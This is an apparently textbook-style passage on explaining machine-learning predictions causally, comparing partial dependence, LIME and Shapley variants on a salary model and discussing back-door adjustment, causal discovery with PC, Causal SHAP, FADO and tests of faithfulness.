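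The last table gives each method's result for the salary model f = 3F − P. Slopes are changes in the prediction per unit increase in the feature. Shares divide the prediction of 5 for the person with P = 1 and F = 2.

| Method | Parental income | School funding | Type of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, ICE | −1 | 3 | Slope |
| ALE | −1 | 3 | Slope |
| Marginal plot | 5 | 2.6 | Slope |
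| Total causal dependence | 5 | 3 | Slope |
| Natural direct dependence | −1 | 3 | Slope |
| Natural indirect dependence | 6 | 0 | Slope |
| Partially controlled dependence, other feature fixed | −1 | 3 | Slope |
| LIME without binning or penalty | −1 | 3 | Slope |
| LIME with default bins | −1.8 | 12.3 | Person's bin compared with the others |
| Marginal Shapley | −1 | 6 | Share |
| Conditional Shapley | 2.4 | 2.6 | Share |
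| Causal Shapley | 2 | 3 | Share |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 5 | 0 | Share |
| Edge intervention | 5 | 0 | Share |
| Causal integrated gradients | 5 | 0 | Share |
| Shapley Flow | −1 directly, 6 through funding | 6 | Credit for outgoing arrows |

Without binning, LIME gives the same slopes as partial dependence because a linear surrogate can match a linear model perfectly, whatever the samples or kernel width. Its coefficients also measure direct effects, so for the model 2.6F, parental income would have a coefficient of zero.

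The LIME software would print different coefficients because, as Patel points out, it reports slopes per standard deviation of the training data when binning is off. Parental income has a standard deviation of 1 and school funding one of about 2.24, so the software would print roughly −1 and 6.7. The 6.7 is close to funding's marginal Shapley value of 6 only by coincidence. For a graduate with average funding, LIME would still print 6.7, but the marginal Shapley value would be zero.

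## Does an effect on the prediction reveal an effect in the world?

The curves and shares in the previous sections explain predictions, but readers often want to know about the outcome itself, for example whether better-funded schools would raise graduates' actual salaries. Under some conditions one curve shows the effect on both, but a model can predict very well even when those conditions don't hold.

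### One formula with two meanings

Zhao and Hastie point out that Friedman's partial dependence formula has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a 1993 formula for estimating causal effects from recorded data. For an outcome Y, a studied feature x_S and the other features x_C, the adjustment is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] p(x_C) dx_C.

Partial dependence uses the prediction f(x_S, x_C) instead of E[Y | x_S, x_C], the average outcome among cases with those feature values. A well-trained model approximates that average, so the two formulas give nearly the same curve.

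The adjustment compares like with like. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, a researcher can compare treated and untreated patients of the same age, then average the differences over the ages of all patients. This works if age is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. In general, the formula gives the causal effect if x_C meets the back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

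- No feature in x_C is a descendant of the studied feature.
- The features in x_C block every back-door path, meaning every path between the studied feature and the outcome that contains an arrow into the studied feature.

A path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable M in the middle of a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B) blocks the path if x_C includes M. If both arrows point into M (A → M ← B), M is a collider and blocks the path by default, but including M or one of its descendants in x_C can open it.

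In an example from Zhao and Hastie, X₄ is a common cause of X₁ and the outcome, so the analyst has to include it. But X₄ is also a collider on the path X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y, so including it opens that path, and the analyst must also include X₃ or X₅. If the outcome causes the studied feature, as a disease causes a symptom, no choice of x_C can meet the criterion.

According to Zhao and Hastie, a causal reading therefore requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal graph to check the criterion, and a suitable plot, such as partial dependence or ICE curves. The first requirement takes more than accuracy on recorded cases, because a model that is accurate on those cases can still make extrapolation errors, as the random forest does in the curved salary example of Loftus and colleagues.

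### Two salary equations behind the same data

Even a perfect prediction model can't replace the second requirement. Suppose 3F − P is exactly the average salary of graduates with parental income P and school funding F, where F = 2P + U as before. Here are two invented equations for the actual salary that both fit:

- Salary = 3F − P + noise. U affects salaries only through school funding.
- Salary = 2F + P + U + noise. U is the strength of the local economy, which raises both school budgets and salaries.

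Substituting U = F − 2P into the second equation gives 3F − P + noise. The recorded data and the best model are therefore the same in both cases, but the effects of interventions differ.

| Change | Effect on the prediction | Effect on salary, first equation | Effect on salary, second equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise F by 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Raise P by 1, hold F fixed | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Raise P by 1, let F respond | 5 | 5 | 5 |

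Under the first equation, P is the only common cause of funding and salary, so the partial dependence slope of 3 is also the real effect of funding on salary. Under the second, the path F ← U → salary stays open, and if a ministry raised funding by one unit, salaries would rise by only 2.

Under the second equation, the slope for parental income has the wrong sign. Among graduates of equally funded schools, those with richer parents tend to come from places with weaker economies, and the model's coefficient combines the influence of parental income with that of the local economy. The total effect of income is 5 in both cases because nothing in either graph causes parental income. We cannot tell which equation is true by testing the model's accuracy.

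### House prices and air pollution

Zhao and Hastie tried the causal reading on data from 506 areas of Boston, which David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld had collected in the 1970s to estimate how much people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median house value, and the studied feature is the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The other features include crime, number of rooms and distance to employment centres.

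To apply the back-door formula, Zhao and Hastie assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, and that those features block every back-door path. The first assumption is plausible, since pollution is more likely to result from things like industry and traffic than to cause them. The second is harder to defend, because it rules out any unrecorded cause of both pollution and house prices.

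They fitted a random forest, boosted trees and Bayesian additive regression trees. The partial dependence curves suggested that prices hardly responded to pollution until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. Harrison and Rubinfeld had assumed a smooth response. The random forest's individual curves all fell sharply at about the same level, so opposite effects were not cancelling out in the average.

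All three models show the drop, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But an unrecorded common cause would distort all three in the same way. All three also use decision trees, which predict in steps and may make the drop look more abrupt than it is. In addition, the Bayesian model's curve behaved oddly between 0.6 and 0.7. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal and note that pollution may stand in for another variable.

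Their other examples show how much a raw trend can overstate an effect. In data on 39,797 online news articles, the emotional tone of the title appeared to change the number of shares by up to 30%, but the effect measured by partial dependence was no more than 10%. Editors usually settle the title late, so it is reasonable to assume that the title didn't influence the other features. In data on 398 car models, acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but its partial dependence was small and differed in direction across the three algorithms.

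Zhao and Hastie conclude that partial dependence plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Padmanabhan and colleagues go further and tell clinical researchers not to use the plots at all for causal questions. This is a sensible default for hospital records, which may not contain doctors' reasons for choosing treatments, but it is too strict when a researcher can defend the assumption that the back-door criterion holds.

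### When other features respond

In the Boston data, houses further from the five main employment centres tend to cost more. The other features are unlikely to affect a house's location, so Zhao and Hastie treat this raw trend as the total effect of distance. The random forest's individual curves slope downward instead. If two districts are alike in every other recorded feature, the model predicts a higher price for the one closer to the employment centres, but the difference is substantial only at distances below 2 on the dataset's scale.

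A likely explanation is that central districts have more crime, which lowers prices. If so, crime is a mediator between distance and price, and the first condition of the back-door criterion excludes it from x_C. Partial dependence still holds crime fixed, because the plot shows direct dependence. *An introduction to Causal Modelling*, a 2025 guide, warns that adjusting for a mediator can block part of the effect or open new spurious paths.

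Reading the curve as a direct effect on real prices also requires assuming that no unrecorded variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Local unemployment, for instance, might raise crime and lower house prices. In the second salary equation, the local economy is such a variable, and it makes a direct effect of 1 appear to be −1.

These conditions conflict with the way developers choose features. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that if all the variables in a graph are observed, adjusting for the direct causes of the studied variable is enough. Developers instead add whatever improves the predictions, including mediators and effects of the outcome. The right set of variables to adjust for also differs from feature to feature. In the salary example, a model must exclude funding to estimate the total effect of parental income, but include parental income to estimate the effect of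 funding. One model's partial dependence plots therefore can't, in general, show the total effects of all its features.

Including a collider can make a harmless variable look protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × (carbohydrates eaten) + 40 × (1 if diabetic, 0 if not) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 and is independent of diabetes. For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% if the intake was 60, but below 1% if it was 110, because the breakfast then explains the high reading.

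A good model should use carbohydrate intake in this way. Its partial dependence plot for intake slopes downward, and conditional Shapley values also show high intake lowering the predicted risk. Someone who read either result as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that eating a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting glucose removes its link to both carbohydrate intake and diabetes, so carbohydrate intake gets a share of zero. But the method still observes the feature being studied, so glucose keeps a positive share even though it is an effect of diabetes in this example. The shares therefore measure how much evidence a feature gives about the outcome, without collider bias, and don't show the effect of changing that feature.

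### A correct account of a model that is wrong about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to the pneumonia records in which patients with asthma were less likely to die. Neural networks had been the most accurate models in the original 1990s project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients after a simpler, rule-based system learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

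Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up one curve for each of 46 features and one term for each of ten pairs of features. Because the prediction is a sum, each curve shows exactly what the model does with a feature. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest on data from 14,199 patients (AUC 0.857 versus 0.846). The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as asthma had in a model from the 1990s.

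The explanation is faithful, meaning that it exactly matches what the model does. The pattern in the data was also real, because asthma patients had received intensive care. But the model was meant to help a hospital decide whom to admit, which requires knowing the risk to a patient who stays at home. Intensive care wasn't among the features, so no plot of the model could separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of the treatment.

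Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Both repairs require medical knowledge from outside the data. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. Skipping a blood urea nitrogen test, which checks kidney function, wouldn't protect a patient, but a missing result also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

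### Misreadings in applied papers

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, list three kinds of claim that have appeared in published applications of attribution methods:

- A feature caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They argue that no standard method supports any of these claims without strong additional assumptions. The salary example refutes the second claim, because school funding has a marginal Shapley value of 6 for the person with F = 2, but one more unit of funding raises the prediction by 3.

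The third claim draws a conclusion about the world from the model, and the asthma term shows how wrong such a conclusion can be. The first claim is more defensible than Sarpong and Commey allow. As Janzing and colleagues argued, an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so the first claim can be true of the number entered into the model. It is a mistake if the writer means the person's real characteristic.

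A method called "causal" may measure effects on the prediction or effects in the world. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines a causal effect as the change in the predicted outcome when one feature switches from 0 to 1 and all the others stay at chosen values. Its method doesn't need a complete causal graph, because a prediction comes after all its inputs and can't affect them. That reasoning doesn't apply to effects in the world, because a real outcome can affect the features, as diabetes affects glucose.

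Similar overstatement occurs in research on how neural networks work internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims from that field and found that the wording of 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. The proportion was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, which suggests that the overstatement comes more from habit in the field than from lack of space. The paper attributes the overstatement to a lack of shared terminology and does not conclude that the underlying results are unreliable.

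### Estimating effects in the world from a table

FADO, which Flaxman and colleagues presented in November 2026, skips the prediction model and estimates effects on the outcome directly from a dataset. The name stands for "Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators". For each feature X, the target is

τ = (E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y).

The features are standardized, so 1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the mean. This is a total effect.

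FADO is a neural network that learns from simulated data:

1. Draw a random causal model from one of 11 families. Some are linear and others curved, and some contain hidden common causes.
2. Simulate a table of 512 cases from it.
3. Calculate the true τ of every feature from the causal model.
4. Adjust the network so that its estimates from the table alone come closer to the true values.

Training repeats this process for 150,000 steps, each with several simulated tables. The network can then take a new table of up to 15 features and, without being given a causal graph, return an estimate for each feature. A second version handles up to 64 features.

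Flaxman and colleagues compared it with SHAP and linear regression on five small causal structures, averaging over 50 simulated examples of each.

| Role of the feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.34 |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Cause that acts through another feature | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
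| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| Effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.64 |

SHAP gives the same score to a cause of the outcome and an effect of it because both help predict the outcome. FADO correctly gives non-causes scores close to zero, but it estimates the real effects at about half their size. Flaxman and colleagues therefore recommend using FADO to rank features, not to measure effects.

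In larger tests on simulated data, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. The test data came from the same kinds of causal model as the training data, which favours FADO, and SHAP isn't designed to estimate these effects. Even causal Shapley values, which were calculated with the true causal model, reached only 0.52 to 0.77, so knowing the graph isn't enough to turn a share of a prediction into the effect of an intervention.

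FADO did less well on real data from a marketing experiment, in which a retailer e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing this column couldn't make anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, while the effect measured in the experiment was 0.22.

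A similar error occurred with a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose true effects researchers had measured experimentally. FADO estimated an effect of 0.92 for a sensor that had no effect on the outcome, and only 0.66 for the strongest real cause, whose true effect was 1.70. Back-door adjustment using the device's known causal graph estimated 0.03 for the sensor. FADO's estimates varied most for such misleading sensors when researchers resampled the data, which could alert a careful user. But the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% to 82% of the time.

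FADO did better on 124 randomized trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, a similar network designed to estimate the effect of one known treatment, reached 0.96. Neither figure is much evidence that the network can tell causes from correlations, because randomization removes confounding and comparing the two groups is enough to estimate the effect.

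The main limitation is that the network can't distinguish between causal models that fit a table equally well, however much it is trained. At best, it can return an average of their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. The two salary equations produce identical tables, so FADO would give the same estimate for school funding in both cases, and at least one estimate would be wrong. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their results were weakest for hidden common causes and for linear models with normally distributed noise, where the direction of an arrow often can't be determined from the data.

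### Who needs which kind of answer

Confounding isn't a problem when explaining a model's predictions, because a researcher can set any input and see what the model returns. The same test isn't possible for the real outcome, since no one can observe how the same graduate would have fared after attending a different school. Estimating an effect on the outcome therefore requires an experiment or assumptions about the causal graph, and making the prediction model more accurate doesn't remove that requirement.

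A developer looking for a fault and a regulator checking whether a bank's algorithm uses a prohibited input both need to know about the model. Their most important discovery may be a feature that has a large effect on the prediction but none in the world. The doctors in the pneumonia project needed medical knowledge as well, because an explanation of the model could show them the asthma term but not that it was dangerous.

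A rejected loan applicant wants a different prediction but has to change something in the world to get it, for example by paying off a debt, and this may change other features too. A total causal dependence plot suits this case because it includes those further changes when it shows the effect on the prediction. It doesn't show whether the applicant would become more likely to repay the loan.

A ministry setting school budgets or a biologist choosing a drug target needs to know the effect on the outcome. For the ministry, the salary model's slope of 3 is at most a reason to test extra funding in randomly selected schools, which would show whether the real effect is 3 or 2.

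## Where the causal graph comes from, and what happens if it is wrong

Total causal dependence plots and causal Shapley values need a causal graph of the features. The graph in the salary example has an arrow from parental income to school funding, but nothing in the data shows that the arrow is right. If it is wrong, the total effect of 5 may be wrong too.

### One dataset, three graphs

Parental income P has variance 1, school funding F has variance 5, and their covariance is 2. If both are normally distributed with mean 0, these three numbers determine their joint distribution completely. At least three causal stories produce exactly this distribution:

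- Parental income affects school funding, as assumed so far. F = 2P + U, where U has variance 1.
- School funding affects parental income, perhaps because good schools attract employers who pay more. P = 0.4F + V, where V has variance 0.2.
- A hidden variable H, such as local industry, affects both. H has variance 8/9, P is H plus noise with variance 1/9, and F is 2.25H plus noise with variance 1/2.

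The model predicts 3F − P in every case, but the total effects differ. If P affects F, the total effect is 5 for parental income and 3 for school funding, as before.

If F affects P, adding one unit to P does not change F, so the prediction falls by 1. Adding one unit to F raises P by 0.4, so the prediction rises by 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. If F and P instead share a hidden common cause, changing one does not change the other, so adding one unit to P still lowers the prediction by 1, but adding one unit to F raises it by 3.

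The table adds the causal Shapley values for the person with P = 1 and F = 2.

| Why P and F are correlated | Total effect of P | Total effect of F | Share of P | Share of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P affects F | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| F affects P | −1 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 5.6 |
| Hidden common cause | −1 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

The effect of funding hardly depends on the graph, but parental income may raise or lower the prediction depending on which graph is used. Data on more graduates wouldn't help to choose between the three graphs, because they all predict the same data.

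### Asking experts, or a language model

Causal graphs traditionally come from expert knowledge. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that a valid graph is hard to obtain and often requires an expert. Like many others, they also assume that the noise terms of different variables are uncorrelated, which they call an oversimplification.

A language model can produce a first draft of the causal graph. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, needed a causal ordering for 12 features in US census data. They started from the ordering of Frye and colleagues, which puts age, sex, race and native country before everything else, and asked ChatGPT whether it was reasonable. ChatGPT criticized the lack of arrows among the other eight features, such as one from education to occupation, and proposed a graph with 26 arrows.

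Lee and colleagues make no causal claim for this graph and call it "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth". Their caution is appropriate because the reply rests on general knowledge, not on evidence about the people in the dataset. Replacing the old ordering with the new graph changed the features' shares.

Like asymmetric Shapley values, their method uses the graph only to rule out orders in which an effect comes before its cause. Only 12 of the 26 arrows affect the permitted orders. Deleting the arrow from age to occupation, for example, changes nothing, because age still comes before education and education before occupation. In a causal dependence plot, deleting the same arrow would remove the direct influence of age on occupation.

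### Ordering groups of features

Heskes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a practitioner to provide a complete causal model, so they ask for a partial ordering instead. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. This produces a chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected lines within them.

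To calculate the expected prediction after setting some features, the algorithm visits the groups in order and draws values for the features that nobody has set:

- In a group with hidden common causes, it draws them given the earlier groups only. Setting one member doesn't change the others.
- In a group with mutual influence, it draws them given the earlier groups and the members already set.

Suppose the user puts parental income and school funding in one group. If a hidden common cause explains their correlation, setting P = 1 leaves average funding at 0. Income's share is then −1 and funding's is 6, the same as the marginal Shapley values. If the two features influence each other, setting P = 1 moves average funding to 2, and setting F = 2 moves average income to 0.8. The shares are then 2.4 for income and 2.6 for funding, the same as the conditional Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues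 prove that, in each case, the shares equal the corresponding Shapley values for any model when all the features are in a single group.

They also applied the method to a neural network that distinguished healthy people from those with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. In the causal ordering, the first group contained age, gender, education and a genetic risk factor, followed by the protein amyloid beta and then two other biological markers. Marginal and causal values were quite similar because the features were only weakly related. In such a case, a mistake in the ordering would probably do little harm.

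### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. One of the oldest is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, and remove the line if they are.
3. Repeat the test for the remaining pairs while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. Remove the line if any of these tests finds independence.
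4. Find variables A and C that have no line between them but are both connected to B. If A and C were independent without holding B fixed, B must be a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
5. Direct any other line if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* illustrates the algorithm with four variables, which could stand for rain, a sprinkler on a timer, a wet pavement and a slippery pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so step 2 removes the line between them. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing about the rain or the sprinkler doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery, so step 3 removes the two lines connecting them to the slippery pavement.

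Three lines remain, all connected to wetness. Rain and the sprinkler were independent without holding wetness fixed, so step 4 draws an arrow from each of them to wetness. An arrow from slipperiness to wetness would create another collider, so step 5 draws the arrow from wetness to slipperiness.

The algorithm can't always find every direction, because different graphs can imply the same independences. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all make A and C independent when B is fixed. *Statistical perspective on functional and causal neural connectomics* explains that PC draws an arrow only if it points the same way in every graph the algorithm finds, and otherwise leaves the line undirected. If parental income and school funding are the only variables, PC draws a line between them but can't determine its direction.

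A third variable can help PC determine the direction of an edge. Suppose a lottery gives some schools an extra grant. If parental income affects funding, grants and income are independent but both are related to funding, so PC correctly makes funding a collider and draws an arrow from income to funding. If funding affects income, grants are related to income too, and PC finds no collider.

But if a hidden variable causes both income and funding, grants and income are again independent, and PC mistakenly draws P → F. The total dependence plot for parental income would then have a slope of 5 instead of −1. PC makes this error because it assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables.

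PC also assumes that effects never cancel out exactly. If actual salaries were 3F − 6P plus noise, the indirect effect of parental income would be 6 and its direct effect −6. PC would find parental income and salary independent and remove the line between them, although parental income affects salary directly.

Limited data cause further errors. *3off2*, which proposes a competing approach, notes that PC's results depend on the threshold used in its statistical tests and on the order in which it processes the variables. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* describes a variant, PC-stable, that removes lines only at the end of each round. The order then no longer affects which lines remain, but the threshold still does.

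### Drawing several graphs at once

Loftus and colleagues drew causal dependence plots for a random forest that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. They used PC to learn the causal graph from a subset of the dataset's nine cell measurements. PC left the edge between cell size and cell shape undirected, so they compared three versions of the graph: shape affects size, size affects shape, and no arrow between them. The apparent effect of cell shape on the prediction depended on the version, especially in the total dependence plot.

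PC's output doesn't allow a graph with no arrow between the two measurements, because the algorithm kept the edge between them. That graph still makes sense if a hidden variable affects both measurements, since changing one would then not change the other.

For their curved salary example, Loftus and colleagues shaded the band between the curves with and without the arrow from parental income to school funding. The same shading in the linear example would give a band from −p to 5p for parental income, but only from 2.6f to 3f for funding. This would show readers that the conclusion about parental income depends more on the graph. The direct dependence curves would have no band, because they are the same under every graph.

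These bands aren't confidence regions. They cover only the graphs that the analyst thought of, and don't show how likely each one is.

Loftus and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong graph in a separate simulation with one feature and two mediators. They gave the prediction model the correct form and drew its plots twice, once with the true causal model and once with a wrong structure for the three features. The wrong structure produced misleading plots, even though the prediction model had learned the true relationships.

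### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combined causal discovery with Shapley values so that the user doesn't have to supply a graph. Their method has five steps:

1. Run PC on the features and the real outcome.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow with an algorithm called IDA, which uses regression and considers the different graphs that PC leaves open. Multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, and add up the paths to get the feature's total effect.
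3. Calculate each feature's contributions as for causal Shapley values, drawing unset features from linear regressions on their parents.
4. Multiply each feature's contributions by its share of the total effects, ignoring signs.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

Step 4 counts indirect effects twice, because the contributions from step 3 already include them. Suppose the method had the correct graph for the salary example, and the total effects on actual salaries were 5 for parental income and 3 for funding. Step 3 would assign 2 to parental income and 3 to funding. Step 4 would multiply these by 5/8 and 3/8 and rescale them to about 2.6 and 2.4, so income would rank above funding.

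Ng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress raised both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking. Coffee had no effect on the risk. As a benchmark, they calculated SHAP values using only smoking and stress.

| | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5.22 | 0.25 | not included |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |
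| Conditional | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Asymmetric | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the benchmark, but it gives zero to any feature without a path to the outcome in the graph, however much the model relies on that feature. Its zero for coffee is therefore weak evidence of whether the model used coffee. KernelSHAP's value of 1.95 suggests that the model did, which a developer would want to know.

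In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected cardiovascular risk only through body mass index. The benchmark values were 0.55 for diet and 3.64 for sleep. Causal SHAP gave 0.24 and 2.24, while KernelSHAP gave −0.19 and 0.32. Causal SHAP was again the closest method overall, though it clearly undervalued sleep.

The results on real patients are much weaker evidence. Ng and colleagues used each method to rank features by importance, added them to a random forest's input from most to least important, and measured how well the forest predicted. On irritable bowel syndrome data, the rankings from Causal SHAP and conditional Shapley values both gave an average AUC of 0.859. On colorectal cancer data, Causal SHAP's ranking gave 0.627 and KernelSHAP's gave 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, and the test measures how useful the features are for prediction,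 not whether the graph is right.

Finding the graph took little time. For the bowel data, with 31 features, PC took 0.26 seconds and IDA 1.56, while the Shapley calculation took about six minutes. The method's assumption that there are no hidden variables is a harder problem. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and a better treatment of uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Which mistakes do the most damage

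*Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a test in which the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the graph for simulated gene activity. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 at finding the genes that drove the simulation. The table shows the score after changes to the arrows among the core genes.

| Change | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
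| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most damage, and false ones had little effect. The paper's explanation is that a false arrow corresponds to no real dependence, so the regression gives it a weight close to zero. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) found that, in the related task of tracing a system fault to its source, adding arrows did not significantly change accuracy, but deleting directed ones lowered it.

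This is reassuring only for false arrows between unrelated features. If a hidden variable causes both parental income and school funding, a false arrow from income to funding gets a weight of 2 because the two are correlated, and the total effect changes from −1 to 5.

A false arrow can change asymmetric Shapley values even if it has zero strength, because it fixes the order in which the features are revealed. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, the model predicts 1 if exactly one of two independent features is present. If each feature is present half the time, the average prediction is ½, and it stays at ½ after we learn either feature alone. When the prediction is 1, the feature revealed last therefore gets the whole difference of ½.

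| Order | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First feature revealed first | 0 | ½ |
| Second feature revealed first | ½ | 0 |
| Average | ¼ | ¼ |

An arrow from the first feature to the second rules out the order that adds the second feature first, so the asymmetric Shapley values become 0 and ½. Causal Shapley values keep both orders, and they stay at ¼ each because an arrow of zero strength doesn't change any expected prediction.

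Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump by training neural networks on small samples and varying the strength of the arrow. As it approached zero, the causal shares of the two features became equal, but the asymmetric shares did not.

The jump occurs only if the features interact. In an additive model with independent features, the order makes no difference. But when the features interact, a borderline statistical test in PC could determine whether a weak arrow appears, and therefore how the asymmetric method divides the credit.

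### Checking an assumed graph

The single-group results of Heskes and colleagues support the reply of Loftus and colleagues that any causal explanation needs causal assumptions. Reading marginal Shapley values as total effects means assuming that hidden variables cause every correlation among the features. Reading conditional values as total effects means assuming that all the features affect one another, which is clearly wrong for season and temperature, because a warm day doesn't change the season.

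The reply has no force against someone who only wants direct effects, since partial dependence shows these without a graph.

Other people can test an explicit graph, but data alone can test only part of it. The correlation between parental income and school funding rules out any graph in which the two are unconnected, but it can't distinguish between the three graphs in the first table.

Experiments could show which of the three graphs is correct. Suppose a government raised budgets at randomly chosen schools. If parents' incomes then rose by 0.4 per unit of added funding, that would show that funding affects income. If incomes stayed the same, the government could then raise the incomes of randomly chosen families. School funding would change if income affects it, but not if a hidden variable explains the correlation. A ministry that only wants to know how school budgets affect the prediction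 could skip both experiments, because that effect is between 2.6 and 3 under all three graphs.

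## Testing an explanation against the model

An analyst can test an explanation of a prediction just by querying the model, whereas testing a causal graph may require an experiment on schools or families. The analyst changes an input and compares the change in the prediction with the explanation. The hard part is deciding which change to make and what effect the explanation implies it should have.

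### Truth about the data and truth about the model

An analyst can check a predicted salary against a recorded one, but no dataset records the correct share of that prediction to attribute to parental income. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew what was important to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it.

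Researchers have proposed many substitutes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation measures, and several studies that tested the measures and found many of the popular ones unreliable.

One substitute is an artificial problem with a known answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish knowing which features determine the outcome in the data from knowing which features influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the second, as the asthma term in the pneumonia model showed.

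The two answers also differ for suppressors, which are features that have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model make better use of other features. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) criticizes SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and other methods for giving importance to suppressors. This criticism is fair if readers want to learn about diabetes, but a model that uses carbohydrate intake does depend on it.

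Many benchmarks generate data from a known rule, train a model on them and use the rule as the answer key. *XAI-Units* (2025) objects that the trained model may not follow the rule, and concludes that the key can be trusted only if the model is handcrafted. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has this weakness because it trained neural networks on simulated tables of 5,000 cases and 20 features but calculated the correct attributions from the rule behind the data. For its linear rule, a feature's correct importance was the absolute value of its weight times its distance from the mean, rescaled so that the importances added up to 1. Apart from the sign and the rescaling, this is the marginal Shapley value, so a benchmark that used this key with correlated features would count conditional Shapley values as wrong by definition.

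When a model is handcrafted, we know what it computes, but that doesn't determine what share of a prediction each feature should get. For the salary model, different methods attribute −1, 2, 2.4 or 5 to parental income.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct importance of a component as the prediction for the full input minus the prediction without that component. They build on a set of computer-generated bird pictures. The program that draws the birds can leave out the wings, so the altered picture is no stranger than the original. With ordinary data, the analyst can't remove a feature this cleanly and has to put some other value in its place.

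### Removing features and keeping them

Most tests on real models remove features anyway. In 2020, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that were designed for text classifiers but also work for other models. Let R be the features listed as important in an explanation.

- Comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the prediction after removing R. A high value means that the prediction depended on the named features.
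- Sufficiency is f(x) minus the prediction when only R remains. A low value means that the named features were enough to support the prediction.

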